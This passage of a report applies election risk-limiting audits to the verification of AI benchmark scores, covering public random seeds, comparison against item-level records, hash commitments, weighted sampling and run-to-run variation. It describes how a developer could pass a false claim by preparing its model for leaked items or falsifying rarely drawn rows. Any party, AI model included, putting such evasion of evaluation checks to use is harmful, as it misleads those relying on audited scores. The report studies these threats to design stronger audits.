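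The size of the benchmark has little effect on how many items an audit needs unless the sample covers a large part of the benchmark. If an audit would need n₀ draws with replacement, it needs roughly n₀N/(n₀ + N) items without replacement, where N is the number of items in the benchmark. This is close to n₀ when the benchmark is very large, and close to N when the claim is so demanding that n₀ is much larger than N. The table gives approximate figures for a correctly reported score of 80% at a 5% risk limit.

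| Tolerance | Draws with replacement | Items without replacement, benchmark of 500 | Items without replacement, benchmark of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,500 | 420 (85%) | 1,700 (34%) |
| 5 points | 430 | 235 (47%) | 395 (8%) |
| 10 points | 116 | 95 (19%) | 114 (2%) |

Election audits usually need to sample only a small share of the ballots. In the Canadian district of Waterloo, voters cast 63,708 ballots in the 2019 federal election, and a simulated audit in *RiLACS* confirmed the winner after sampling about 160 of them, or 0.25%. Election auditors can often ignore the choice between sampling with and without replacement, because *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* finds little difference until the sample reaches about 20% of the ballots. For a 500-item benchmark, 20% is 100 items, and most audits would sample more than that.

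Sampling saves even less work on smaller benchmarks. Confirming a score of 75.8% on GPQA-Diamond to within 5 points would take about 140 of its 198 items, so an auditor might reasonably run them all. A polling audit therefore saves a lot of work only on benchmarks with thousands of items, or for claims much weaker than the reported score. Uneven sampling, which gives some items a higher chance of selection, can sometimes reduce the number of items needed.

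Claims about rare failures also need large samples. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed every item on a safety test, and the auditor wants to confirm that it fails less than 1% of the time. The threshold is now 99%. If the auditor bets the maximum each time, every pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, so the evidence reaches 20 after 299 passes in a row. This matches the familiar calculation, in which a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, just under 5%, of passing 299 draws in a row. If the auditor samples without replacement from a list of 500 items, 225 passes in a row are enough.

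With the maximum bet, one failure takes the evidence to zero permanently, so only a full re-run could then settle the claim. An auditor who expects an occasional failure can bet less. With a bet suited to a failure rate of 0.2%, the evidence reaches 20 after 373 draws with replacement, instead of 299, if there are no failures. If there is one failure, it can still reach 20, at 574 draws. The auditor has to choose between these bets before seeing any failures.

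### Drawing the items in public

All of these guarantees require a random draw. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn that someone who compromises the randomness can get an audit to approve the wrong winner. The same could happen in a benchmark audit. In the worked example, fewer than 50 correct answers at the start are enough to confirm the claim. A developer that knew the order in advance could prepare its model for those items and pass with a true score of 60%.

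For this reason, the draw has to come after the developer has published the claim and the settings for the re-run. By then, the auditor should have fixed the risk limit and the method for choosing bets. An auditor could also cheat, by picking hard items or by drawing several samples and keeping the one that gives the preferred result. Both sides need a draw that neither controls and that anyone can check.

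Georgia uses dice to choose which ballots to audit. On May 28, 2026, after the machine counts from the May 19 primary were in, officials opened the secretary of state's office to the public, and twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die to make a 20-digit number (Georgia Recorder, 2026). The number determined which ballots election workers in the state's 159 counties would count by hand before the certification deadline of June 5. The audit had a risk limit of 5%. On June 3, officials announced that it had confirmed the outcomes of both contests they checked (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026).

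Computers could produce random numbers more easily, but the audience would have to trust them. After a similar dice roll for the audit of the 2024 presidential election, state official Gabriel Sterling told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the audit removes the argument that "the computers did something".

The dice supply only a starting number, or seed, which a computer program turns into a long list of selections. The same seed always gives the same list. According to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, the California county publishes its seed and names the program it uses with its list of ballots, so observers can reproduce the sample. Colorado publishes its seed digit by digit and uses open-source software, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). *STAR-Vote (2012)*,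 a design for a voting system, also calls for the public to help generate the seed.

A benchmark audit could copy the method almost unchanged. Before the roll, the auditor would publish the program and a numbered list of the items. The program would combine the seed with each item's number, pass the result through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and sort the items by the output. This puts the items in a random order, so the auditor can sample them without replacement. A 20-digit seed has 10²⁰ possible values, so a developer can't prepare for all of them. The auditor must not renumber the items after the roll, because that would change the order.

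Once the dice are rolled to set the public seed, everyone, including the developer, knows which items will be sampled. In an election, officials can lock up the ballots before the roll. An auditor has similar protection if they already hold a fixed copy of the model, but not if they get answers from the developer's servers.

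## Comparing re-runs with the developer's item-by-item record

A polling audit needs many draws because it has to distinguish a model that gets 20% of the items wrong from one that gets 25% wrong. Both produce plenty of wrong answers, so each wrong answer is weak evidence. If the developer has an item-level record, the auditor can instead compare re-runs with it and look for errors in the record. An accurate record has few or no errors, while one that overstates the score by 5 points has many, so the two are much easier to tell apart. In the worked example, a comparison audit can need as few as 59 draws, against about 430 for polling.

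### From the record to the draw

The audit has four steps.

1. Before the draw, the developer commits to its record, which here has 500 rows, one for each item, marked correct or incorrect.
2. The auditor adds up the rows. They should show 400 correct answers. If they show 397, the record supports a score of only 79.4%, and the room for error shrinks from 5 points to 4.4. If they show 375 or fewer, the developer's own record contradicts the claim.
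3. A public dice roll puts the items in random order.
4. The auditor re-runs the items in that order and compares each outcome with its row.

*You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit of this kind that San Francisco tried in 2019 on its election for district attorney. Software first recounted the machine records to check that they gave the reported winner. Auditors then compared 200 paper ballots with the machine records of those ballots, which brought the estimated risk down to 0.3%, below the 5% limit. Three pairs of people entered the data in less than an hour, not counting the time to retrieve the ballots.

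The pilot covered only mail ballots because the voting system could not match other paper ballots to their records, and the candidate who won the mail vote lost the election. Similarly, if a developer has records for only some benchmark items, an audit can confirm only the score on those items, unless the auditor assumes the worst about the rest.

### Measuring overstatement

In an election, Stark measures the error in each record with the same assorter that turns votes into numbers. If A(cᵢ) is the value of the machine's record of ballot i and A(bᵢ) is the value of the ballot itself, the overstatement is

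ωᵢ = A(cᵢ) − A(bᵢ).

Suppose Alice is the reported winner over Bob. If the machine recorded a vote for Alice but the paper shows a vote for Bob, the overstatement is 1. If the machine recorded a vote for Alice but the paper is blank, it is ½. If the machine recorded a vote for Bob but the paper shows a vote for Alice, it is −1, and correcting the error would widen Alice's lead. Alice won if and only if the average overstatement is less than half her reported margin. With a reported result of 55% to 45%, the average has to be below 0.05.

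A benchmark score needs only a subtraction. If rᵢ is the recorded outcome on item i and xᵢ is the re-run outcome, then

Dᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ.

D is 1 for an overstatement, 0 for a match and −1 for an understatement, where the developer marked an answer wrong but the model's answer was right in the re-run. The average of D over all items is the recorded score minus the full re-run score. The recorded score is 0.80, so the claim that a full re-run would exceed 75% is true exactly when the average of D is below the tolerance, 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05.

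The betting test can use these numbers once they are in assorter form. For a tolerance d, each item has the value (1 − Dᵢ)/(2 − 2d), and the claim is true when the average exceeds one half. Stark's general formula for comparison audits gives the same expression. In the example, a match has the value 0.526, an overstatement 0 and an understatement 1.053.

The claim is still about the full re-run score, so errors in the record, whether careless or dishonest, can't raise the risk above 5%. They only make the audit longer, because they turn up as overstatements.

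### What a clean sample costs, and what an error adds

If the claim is false, the values of D add up to at least 25. No item can contribute more than 1, so at least 25 of the 500 rows must be overstated. A random draw has at most a 95% chance of missing all of them, and the chance that 59 draws in a row miss them is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the model answers identically each time and the developer recorded its answers honestly, every re-run matches its row and the audit ends after 59 draws.

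If the items are drawn without replacement, 56 are enough. The table compares the two kinds of audit for a correctly reported score of 80% on 500 items, at a 5% risk limit.

| Tolerance | Overstated rows needed to make the claim false | Items in a polling audit | Items in a comparison audit with no mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | 420 | 129 |
| 5 points | 25 | 235 | 56 |
| 10 points | 50 | 95 | 28 |

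Halving the tolerance quadruples the draws needed in a polling audit but only doubles them in a comparison audit, before allowing for repeated items. Comparison also makes sampling worthwhile on small benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, an auditor could confirm a score of 75.8% to within 5 points by comparing 51 of the 198 items, while a polling audit would need about 140.

The 59-draw test bets the maximum on every draw, so one overstatement forces a full re-run. With a smaller bet, tuned to a 1% overstatement rate, each match multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each overstatement multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. A clean audit then takes 73 draws. Each overstatement cancels about 39 matches, so an audit with one overstatement takes 113 draws and an audit with two takes 153. An understatement multiplies the evidence by 1.88, about as much as 15 matches do.

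An audit that finds three overstatements still needs only 193 draws, less than half as many as polling. But most models' answers vary from run to run, so some re-runs will differ by chance from even an honest record.

### Counting mismatches in either direction

The effect of one wrong record is easy to calculate for a percentage of correct answers, because each item moves the score by the same known amount, but it is hard to calculate under some voting systems. For those systems, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More With Less*, ignore the direction of errors. They find the smallest number of records that would have to be wrong for the outcome to be wrong, or a lower bound on that number, and test whether the total number of mismatches is smaller.

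They simulated 1,000 audits for each combination of margin, election size and mismatch rate. The table gives some of their average sample sizes for 10,000 ballots. The margin here is the share of records that would have to be wrong.

| Margin | No mismatches | 0.3% mismatches | 1% mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 308 | 1,022 | 9,557 |
| 2% | 152 | 294 | 1,321 |
| 3% | 101 | 160 | 443 |
| 6% | 50 | 61 | 106 |
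| 10% | 30 | 34 | 45 |

The method requires few checks when mismatches are rare compared with the margin, and a full or nearly full count when they are not. Ek and colleagues also applied it to the 2022 Scottish council elections, in which voters rank candidates for several seats. No efficient audit existed for such elections with more than two seats. In one Aberdeen ward with 4,997 ballots, at least 5.08% of the records would have to be wrong for the reported result to be wrong. The simulated audits needed to check 59 ballots when there were no mismatches and 79 when the mismatch rate was 0.3%.

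For an ordinary benchmark score, the test would be whether fewer than 25 of the 500 rows are wrong. This test is easy to explain, and passing it would also show that the record is accurate item by item. But it ignores whether each error raises or lowers the score. If 20 rows are overstated and 20 are understated, the score is exactly right, yet the 40 mismatches would trigger a full re-run. The method makes more sense for a composite index or a ranking, if the auditor can calculate how many rows would have to be wrong to change the result but not the effect of each one.

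Real re-runs can easily exceed such a limit. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) carried out something close to a comparison audit, but without the sampling. They re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which they consider consistent with randomness in the models' output. With 8% mismatches and a 5-point tolerance, an audit based on mismatches would go to a full re-run even if the errors cancelled out, while an audit that uses D could still stop early.

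### Checking the list of items

The auditor also needs a reliable list to draw from. In elections this is the ballot manifest, which gives the number of ballots in each batch. Errors in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate an audit, so officials may have to handle every ballot to build it. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, estimate that building the manifest takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

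Their alternative starts with a rough count that doesn't depend on software, for example from weighing the ballots. Officials compare the voting machines' batch counts with this rough count, which rules out large errors, and then count a random sample of batches by hand. In their model of California with a 3% margin, this cuts the time for a comparison audit by a factor of about 438.

Auditors don't need this saving for public benchmarks, because anyone can download the item list and count the items. The warning about untrusted lists still applies, so the auditor should take the list from the benchmark's publisher. The auditor should also check the text of each item, because the same instructions can produce different lists. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran HELM's Entity Matching benchmark, the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so they got a different selection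 of items than the official run had and couldn't compare any individual items.

Duplicate numbers are another danger. Fuller and colleagues also propose drawing a paper ballot first, then looking up the record for the number printed on it. If several ballots carry the same number, they all lead to one record. A cheat could then invent records under numbers that appear on no ballot, and no draw would reach them. Their audit therefore also checks the sample for repeated numbers. A benchmark auditor who draws from the official list and then looks up the developer's rows works in the same order. If the item names are public, a computer can check in advance that every item has exactly one row.

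### When an outcome is missing

Some ballots and some outcomes go missing. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011), a design for a public ballot-level audit, counts a sampled ballot that nobody can find as a vote for the runner-up. If a ballot's record is missing, it assumes that the machine recorded a vote for the winner. As in Stark's rule for missing ballots, each missing ballot or record counts against the reported result, so the risk limit still holds.

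For a benchmark, the rules would be as follows.

| What happened | How the auditor counts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or ran out of time under the developer's stated rules | As those rules say, usually as a wrong answer | An ordinary outcome |
| The re-run crashed or its log is lost | Re-run counted as wrong | An overstatement if the developer recorded a correct answer, otherwise a match |
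| The developer has no row for the item, or withholds it | Record counted as correct | An overstatement if the re-run is wrong, otherwise a match |
| Both outcomes are missing | Record counted as correct, re-run as wrong | An overstatement |

The auditor should decide before the draw how many times to retry a crashed run. Otherwise they could keep retrying it until they got the answer they wanted.

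The effect of empty answers on the audit depends on whether they are in the developer's record or in the re-runs. In one HELM benchmark, Batzner and colleagues found that the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were empty and had scored zero, while their own re-runs produced text and earned low scores above zero. These differences are understatements, which can't help a developer pass a false claim. If a fault in the serving software had left the re-runs empty instead, every item recorded as correct would have become an overstatement, and the audit would probably have gone to a full re-run.

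An auditor may know in advance that some items won't run, such as the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI leaves out. To limit their effect on the audit, the auditor can exclude them from the draw and assume that all 16 are overstated, as the Marin County auditors did with two batches. The claim would then be false only if at least nine of the other 484 items were also overstated. Ruling that out takes 136 clean re-runs instead of 56.

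### How much item-level data is public

Every benchmark run produces item-level outcomes, and common evaluation software saves them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators routinely discard these outcomes after calculating the total and should publish them by default instead. The paper also introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, built partly by converting results that projects such as HELM had already released.

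Every Eval Ever, a project described by Batzner and colleagues, provides a shared format for evaluation results. One file holds the total score and the settings, and an optional second file holds the outcome of each item. The first file can include the second file's row count and its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the second file. Once the project has accepted a record, contributors can't edit it and have to file corrections separately. This is close to the commitment a comparison audit needs.

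The project launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, and by May it held more than 200,000 results. But about 71% of its runs came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers usually report only totals. Its list of sources shows 108 of roughly 230,000 runs from Google DeepMind and doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. An auditor could try the method now on some academic and independent results, but for most scores that leading developers report, the auditor would first have to ask the developer for the item-by-item record.

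### Committing to a record without publishing it

Developers and benchmark authors have a reason to withhold some of the item-by-item record. Published test questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness also helps developers filter test questions out of training data and helps outsiders detect contamination. It accepts safeguards such as held-out items, verified access and release after an embargo.

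The risk of leaking test content is a good reason to withhold full transcripts, which often contain worked solutions, but a poor reason to withhold item-by-item outcomes. A list of 500 ones and zeros, marking each item correct or incorrect, reveals no questions or answers. If the benchmark's items are public, a comparison audit needs nothing else from the developer before the auditor draws the sample. On a multiple-choice test, the developer should leave out the letters the model chose, since a strong model's choices are nearly an answer key.

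If the items are private, or the auditor also wants to inspect transcripts, the developer can use hash commitments. Benaloh and colleagues designed a version to protect voters, whose full ballots can reveal who cast them. Officials publish every vote but replace the ballot's number with a code. Anyone can add up the votes without being able to tell which ballot a vote came from until officials reveal the number behind its code.

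For a benchmark, the developer would choose a long random number, called a salt, for each item and calculate

yᵢ = H(item i, transcript i, saltᵢ),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It would publish each yᵢ next to the outcome for that item. After the draw, it would reveal the item, transcript and salt for the sampled rows only, and the auditor would recalculate the codes to check that they match.

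The method relies on the hash being binding, so the developer can't find a different item or transcript that gives the same code. The hash must also be hiding, which means that nobody can learn from the code what went into it. Without the salt, people could guess an item's contents, calculate the code and see whether it matched. Benaloh and colleagues recommend salts of at least 128 bits. A single checksum for a whole file is binding too, but the developer would have to release the entire file to prove what one row contained.

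Because the item names are hidden, the auditor can't check for duplicate items in advance, but they can check that there are 500 rows with 500 different codes. If a developer entered an easy item twice, some other item would have no row. If the auditor drew that item, they would count the missing record as correct.

Each row the developer opens to everyone uses up a private item, so an audit of 56 items would expose 11% of a 500-item benchmark. The developer could instead open the rows only to the auditor, but the public would then have to trust the auditor's report that the codes matched. As a compromise, the developer could embargo the sampled rows, showing them to the auditor immediately and to everyone else once the benchmark is out of use.

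## Choosing which items to re-run

The audits described so far give every item the same chance of selection, but an auditor can learn more from some items than from others. In a comparison audit, a row that the developer marked incorrect can't overstate the score. In the worked example, the auditor can therefore leave out those 100 rows and draw only from the 400 marked correct. The claim is false only if at least 25 of the 400 are overstated, and 44 clean re-runs rule that out at a 5% risk limit, compared with 56 when drawing from all 500 rows. This works less well if the model's answers vary between runs, because the auditor misses any understatements in the other 100 rows that would have offset chance overstatements.

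To save more, the auditor needs some idea of which outcomes are uncertain, and a way to correct for drawing those items more often.

### Correcting for unequal chances

Suppose an auditor is unsure about 200 of the 500 items and fairly confident about the other 300, and draws each uncertain item three times as often as each of the others. Two thirds of the draws then fall on uncertain items, which make up only 40% of the benchmark, so a plain average would be misleading. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each outcome by the ratio of its item's chance of being drawn to its chance under an even draw. An outcome on an uncertain item is multiplied by 0.6, and an outcome on any other item by 1.8. Over many draws, the two groups get 40% and 60% of the weight, which match their shares of the benchmark.

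The auditor can also use predictions. If qᵢ is the chance of drawing item i and pᵢ is a prediction of its outcome, then each draw gives the estimate

φᵢ = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N + (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(N qᵢ).

The first term is the score that the predictions imply. The second corrects it using the error on the sampled item. Averaging the second term over all possible draws cancels each qᵢ and leaves the average of xᵢ − pᵢ over the whole benchmark. The average of φᵢ is therefore exactly μ, the full re-run score, however bad the predictions are. If the predictions imply 80% and a full re-run would give 70%, the corrections average −10 percentage points.

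The comparison audit is a special case of this formula in which the developer's record supplies the predictions, every item has the same chance of being chosen, and φᵢ equals 0.80 − Dᵢ. Predictions from another source could help when the developer won't share a record.

To test the claim, the auditor bets on φᵢ in the same way as on a plain outcome, multiplying the evidence by 1 + λ(φᵢ − 0.75) at each draw. Because φᵢ averages μ even when the predictions are wrong, the earlier proof still applies and the risk stays within 5%. Wrong predictions only make the audit longer. Every item must have some chance of selection, and the auditor must set the predictions and selection chances before seeing each draw's outcome, though both can depend on earlier outcomes.

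### Transactions of different sizes

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts risk-limiting audits from elections to accounting. The auditor estimates what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated, and checking a single transaction can take a lot of skilled work. The auditor draws transactions without replacement, multiplies each one's misstated fraction by its share of the money, and divides the result by its chance of selection. The error bound holds for any random rule for choosing the next transaction. The audit continues until the range for the misstated fraction is narrow enough, whereas an election audit tests an announced figure.

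Ideally, the auditor would draw each transaction in proportion to the misstated money in it, but that would require knowing the misstatements in advance. The auditor can instead draw in proportion to reported value. Shekhar and colleagues simulated companies whose large transactions were, on average, 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Drawing by value worked better than drawing evenly, especially when only a few transactions were large. With an even draw and the betting test alone, the auditor had to check every transaction to get a range 5 points wide.

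An auditor may also have an AI system's guess at how misstated each transaction is. The auditor can sample transactions in proportion to value times predicted error, but this requires a known limit on how wrong the predictions can be. Alternatively, the auditor can keep sampling by value and use the predictions only to reduce noise, giving them a weight based on the results so far. In the simulations, this second method needed many fewer checks when the predictions were good, and gave the predictions little weight when they were poor.

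Most benchmarks weight every item equally, so sampling items in proportion to their weight is the same as sampling them uniformly. Weighted sampling would help with a composite index that gives some items more weight. For an ordinary score, an auditor without an item-level record needs another source of predictions.

### Predictions from earlier models

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. They collected results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, then used the older half of the models to predict the newer half's results. Their method describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, which together give the chance of a correct answer, and it updates the new model's numbers after every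 question. Early on, it favors questions that would reveal the most about the model. Later, it favors questions with uncertain outcomes, giving one with a 50% predicted chance of a correct answer about five times the weight of one with a 99% chance.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave as narrow a range as about 7,500 drawn evenly. The advantage was small when only 0.1% of the historical results were available. On GPQA, with no historical results for that benchmark and predictions carried over from MMLU-Pro, matching the method's range took at most 1.32 times as many evenly drawn questions.

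These ranges can't yet support a risk limit. Their 95% guarantee is approximate, becomes more accurate as the sample grows, and holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. In the experiments, the ranges contained the true score close to 95% of the time. But when Wu and colleagues calculated a simple exact range for 1,200 questions, it came to plus or minus 157 percentage points. Their method also samples with replacement, so it can draw the same question more than once. This is a drawback on a 500-item benchmark, where an audit may need nearly half the items. When they excluded questions already asked, the ranges missed the true score too often in larger samples.

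### When an even draw does better

Hsu and Shekhar use the same kind of predictions in their confidence sequences. Their guarantee also covers the score on a fixed list of outcomes, which is what a risk-limiting audit tests. They identify two causes of slow progress.

The first is poor predictions, which leave large errors to correct. The second is sampling that concentrates too heavily on a few items. If an item has a tiny chance of selection, its outcome gets a huge weight when it is drawn, so the auditor has to bet cautiously on every draw. In Hsu and Shekhar's formula, the largest allowed bet against a score of 75% is 1/(0.75 + w), where w is the largest possible item weight. When all items are equally likely to be drawn, w is 1 and the limit is 0.57. If the least likely item has a twentieth of that chance, w is 20 and the limit falls to 0.048.

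They simulated five models on 500 questions, with accuracies from 16% to 94%, using a history of earlier models that averaged 26%. Progress was slower for the models least like the earlier ones. No selection rule was best for every model, but an even draw combined with the betting test was competitive for all five. In another experiment, they removed prediction error by supplying the true probabilities, and the betting test still did much worse with concentrated sampling than with an even draw. The evidence is limited, with 16 runs per setting in the five-model experiment. The software also checks only a grid of possible scores, a shortcut that they warn is not valid in general.

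Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found much the same in a setting where items arrive in a fixed order and the analyst decides whether to obtain the true answer for each. They re-ran a published method that gives equal weight to an uncertainty-guided rule and an even one. Dropping the uncertainty-guided rule made the ranges slightly narrower on a post-election survey and gave comparable, often narrower, ranges on three other datasets.

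A leading developer's newest model is probably hard to predict, because most past results come from weaker models. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a related finding by Zhang and colleagues that simple random sampling is hard to beat, particularly on unseen systems.

### Small subsets and targeted searches

Inverse-probability weighting requires every item to have a known, positive chance of selection. A fixed subset of "representative" items doesn't meet that condition, because items outside it can't be selected.

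*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' full scores must be before such a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method did this for models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 points apart on GPQA. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, about half the pairs among 32 models of the same size were too close to rank reliably. By about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the specialized methods.

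In newer comparisons, some selection methods beat random selection and others do worse. For 32-task subsets of OSWorld, a test of computer use, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an average error of 5.95 points with random selection, 4.42 with the best method and 8.08 with the worst. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that subsets chosen from the questions alone, without any model's results, often have much larger errors than random ones. Random subsets do well on average, but *HoloCosm* (2026) shows that individual ones vary a lot. A risk-limiting audit allows for an unlucky random draw by continuing to sample, whereas a fixed subset has no similar protection if its items don't represent a new model's overall performance.

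Other auditors search for failures. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor use the results so far, in any way, to choose which kinds of case to test next. The auditor bets that the system scores below a threshold on some sizeable group of cases, and reports a failure if the evidence reaches 1/α. Once the auditor has used up an agreed budget, a second test checks whether the system has passed this particular search.

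Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. With a threshold of 83%, an audit of the overall score would confirm the claim, while the targeted search adapted to concentrate on the weak categories. Some searches reached a conclusion after only about 20 cases. Zhou and colleagues note that this sampling can't test average performance, because the auditor deliberately seeks out hard cases. A pass also means little if the auditor is bad at finding failures. In their simulations, less adaptive auditors often passed systems with a real weakness.

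### When some tasks cost more

Agent tasks can differ widely in cost. A uniform random draw ignores these differences, and *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) confirms that a random 10% of tasks costs 10% of the total on average. Other selection rules can change the cost considerably. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a fifth of SWE-bench Verified cost $47 under one selection method and $80 under another.

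Running the cheapest tasks first saves money but can leave out whole types of task. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) tested this approach on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Running a quarter of the tasks this way cost only 11.5% of the total, but the selection always missed some of the task groups needed to reach the full benchmark's conclusion. The cost-aware method in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also stopped choosing some relatively expensive algebra and reading questions. An auditor who selected items this way would have to assume the worst possible result for every item left out.

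A weighted draw can select expensive tasks less often without excluding them. For a given budget, precision is highest when each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to √(vᵢ/cᵢ), where vᵢ is the expected squared error of its prediction and cᵢ is its cost. Suppose 400 tasks cost $1 each, 100 cost $16 each, and vᵢ is the same for all of them. Each expensive task is then a quarter as likely to be drawn as a cheap one. The auditor needs 36% more draws than with a uniform draw to reach the same precision, but the average draw costs $1.88 instead of $4, so the total cost falls by 36%.

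### What the developer can learn from the rule

None of these methods was designed to guard against a developer who is trying to get a false claim through the audit. If the selection rule and the historical data are public, the developer can calculate each item's chance of selection and falsify the entries for the items least likely to be selected.

Making only some of the draws from the suspect rows limits this. In the comparison audit, suppose the auditor suspects 100 of the 400 rows marked correct, because earlier models usually failed those items. The auditor makes some draws evenly from all 400 rows and the rest from the 100 suspect rows. The table shows the effect of different mixtures when the auditor draws with replacement at a 5% risk limit.

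| Share of draws spread evenly | Clean draws needed to confirm the claim | Average draws to find an error if all 25 are in suspect rows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 | 16 |
| 50% | 95 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 478 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 958 | 4.2 |
| None | Cannot confirm | 4 |

To confirm the claim, the auditor has to rule out 25 errors anywhere, including in the rows drawn least often. An even draw does this fastest. Guided draws find errors sooner if the auditor's suspicions are right, but they take longer to confirm an accurate record. Wu and colleagues use a 5% even share by default to stop the weights from growing too large. That share would be far too small here. An auditor who used it, ignored the weights and stopped after 47 clean draws could miss all 25 errors 86% of the time.

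The auditor should announce the selection rule after the developer commits to its record but before the dice roll. A developer could still guess an obvious rule. If the rule adapts to earlier outcomes, a developer that serves the answers could also predict which items are likely to come next, unless the auditor can hide the sample.

The safest way to use predictions is to give every item the same chance of being drawn and use the predictions only in the correction term. The developer then learns nothing from the selection rule. The auditor can still make fewer draws. In the polling audit, predictions that halved the average squared error would roughly halve the 430 draws.

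## Why an honest re-run can give a different score

A comparison audit of the worked example can stop after 59 draws, but only if every re-run matches the developer's record. A model's answers can change from one run to the next, unlike the marks on a paper ballot, so even an honest record will produce some mismatches.

Some of these mismatches are due to chance and go in both directions, so they make the audit longer but leave the average score unchanged. But a different prompt or a smaller token budget can move the whole score up or down, and drawing more items won't correct for that.

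### Why one model gives two answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The software always picks the most likely token at a temperature of zero, but often picks less likely ones at a high temperature.

Even at temperature zero, a model often doesn't give the same answer every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, this format can only store numbers about 0.008 apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, each result rounds back to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.008.

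On a shared server, the chips add numbers in an order that depends on how many other requests are running. The server processes requests in batches, and the chips divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42*. This changes the results only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

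Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models at a temperature of zero, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions, and about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

Exact repeatability slows the server, though. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and required a repeatable answer for just one, the server's throughput fell by 56%. Some methods for checking which model produced an answer also need repeatable output.

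Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified. In the same harness, the model averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. An auditor therefore has to use the developer's temperature and accept the noise.

### How much a full run varies

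Bjarnason and colleagues ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified items ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. Within each combination, nothing changed between runs, yet the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points and were no smaller at a temperature of zero.

Agents are especially variable because an early difference affects every later step. In two runs at zero temperature, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. On tasks with partial credit, the score for a single task can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

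The size of the variation depends on how many items are uncertain. If the model has a chance pᵢ of solving item i, the standard error of one run's score is

√(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N.

For 500 items and an average of 80%, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, the figure given earlier. If the model always solves 350 items, never solves 50, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 100, the average is still 80%, but the standard error is √(100 × 0.25)/500, or 1.0 point.

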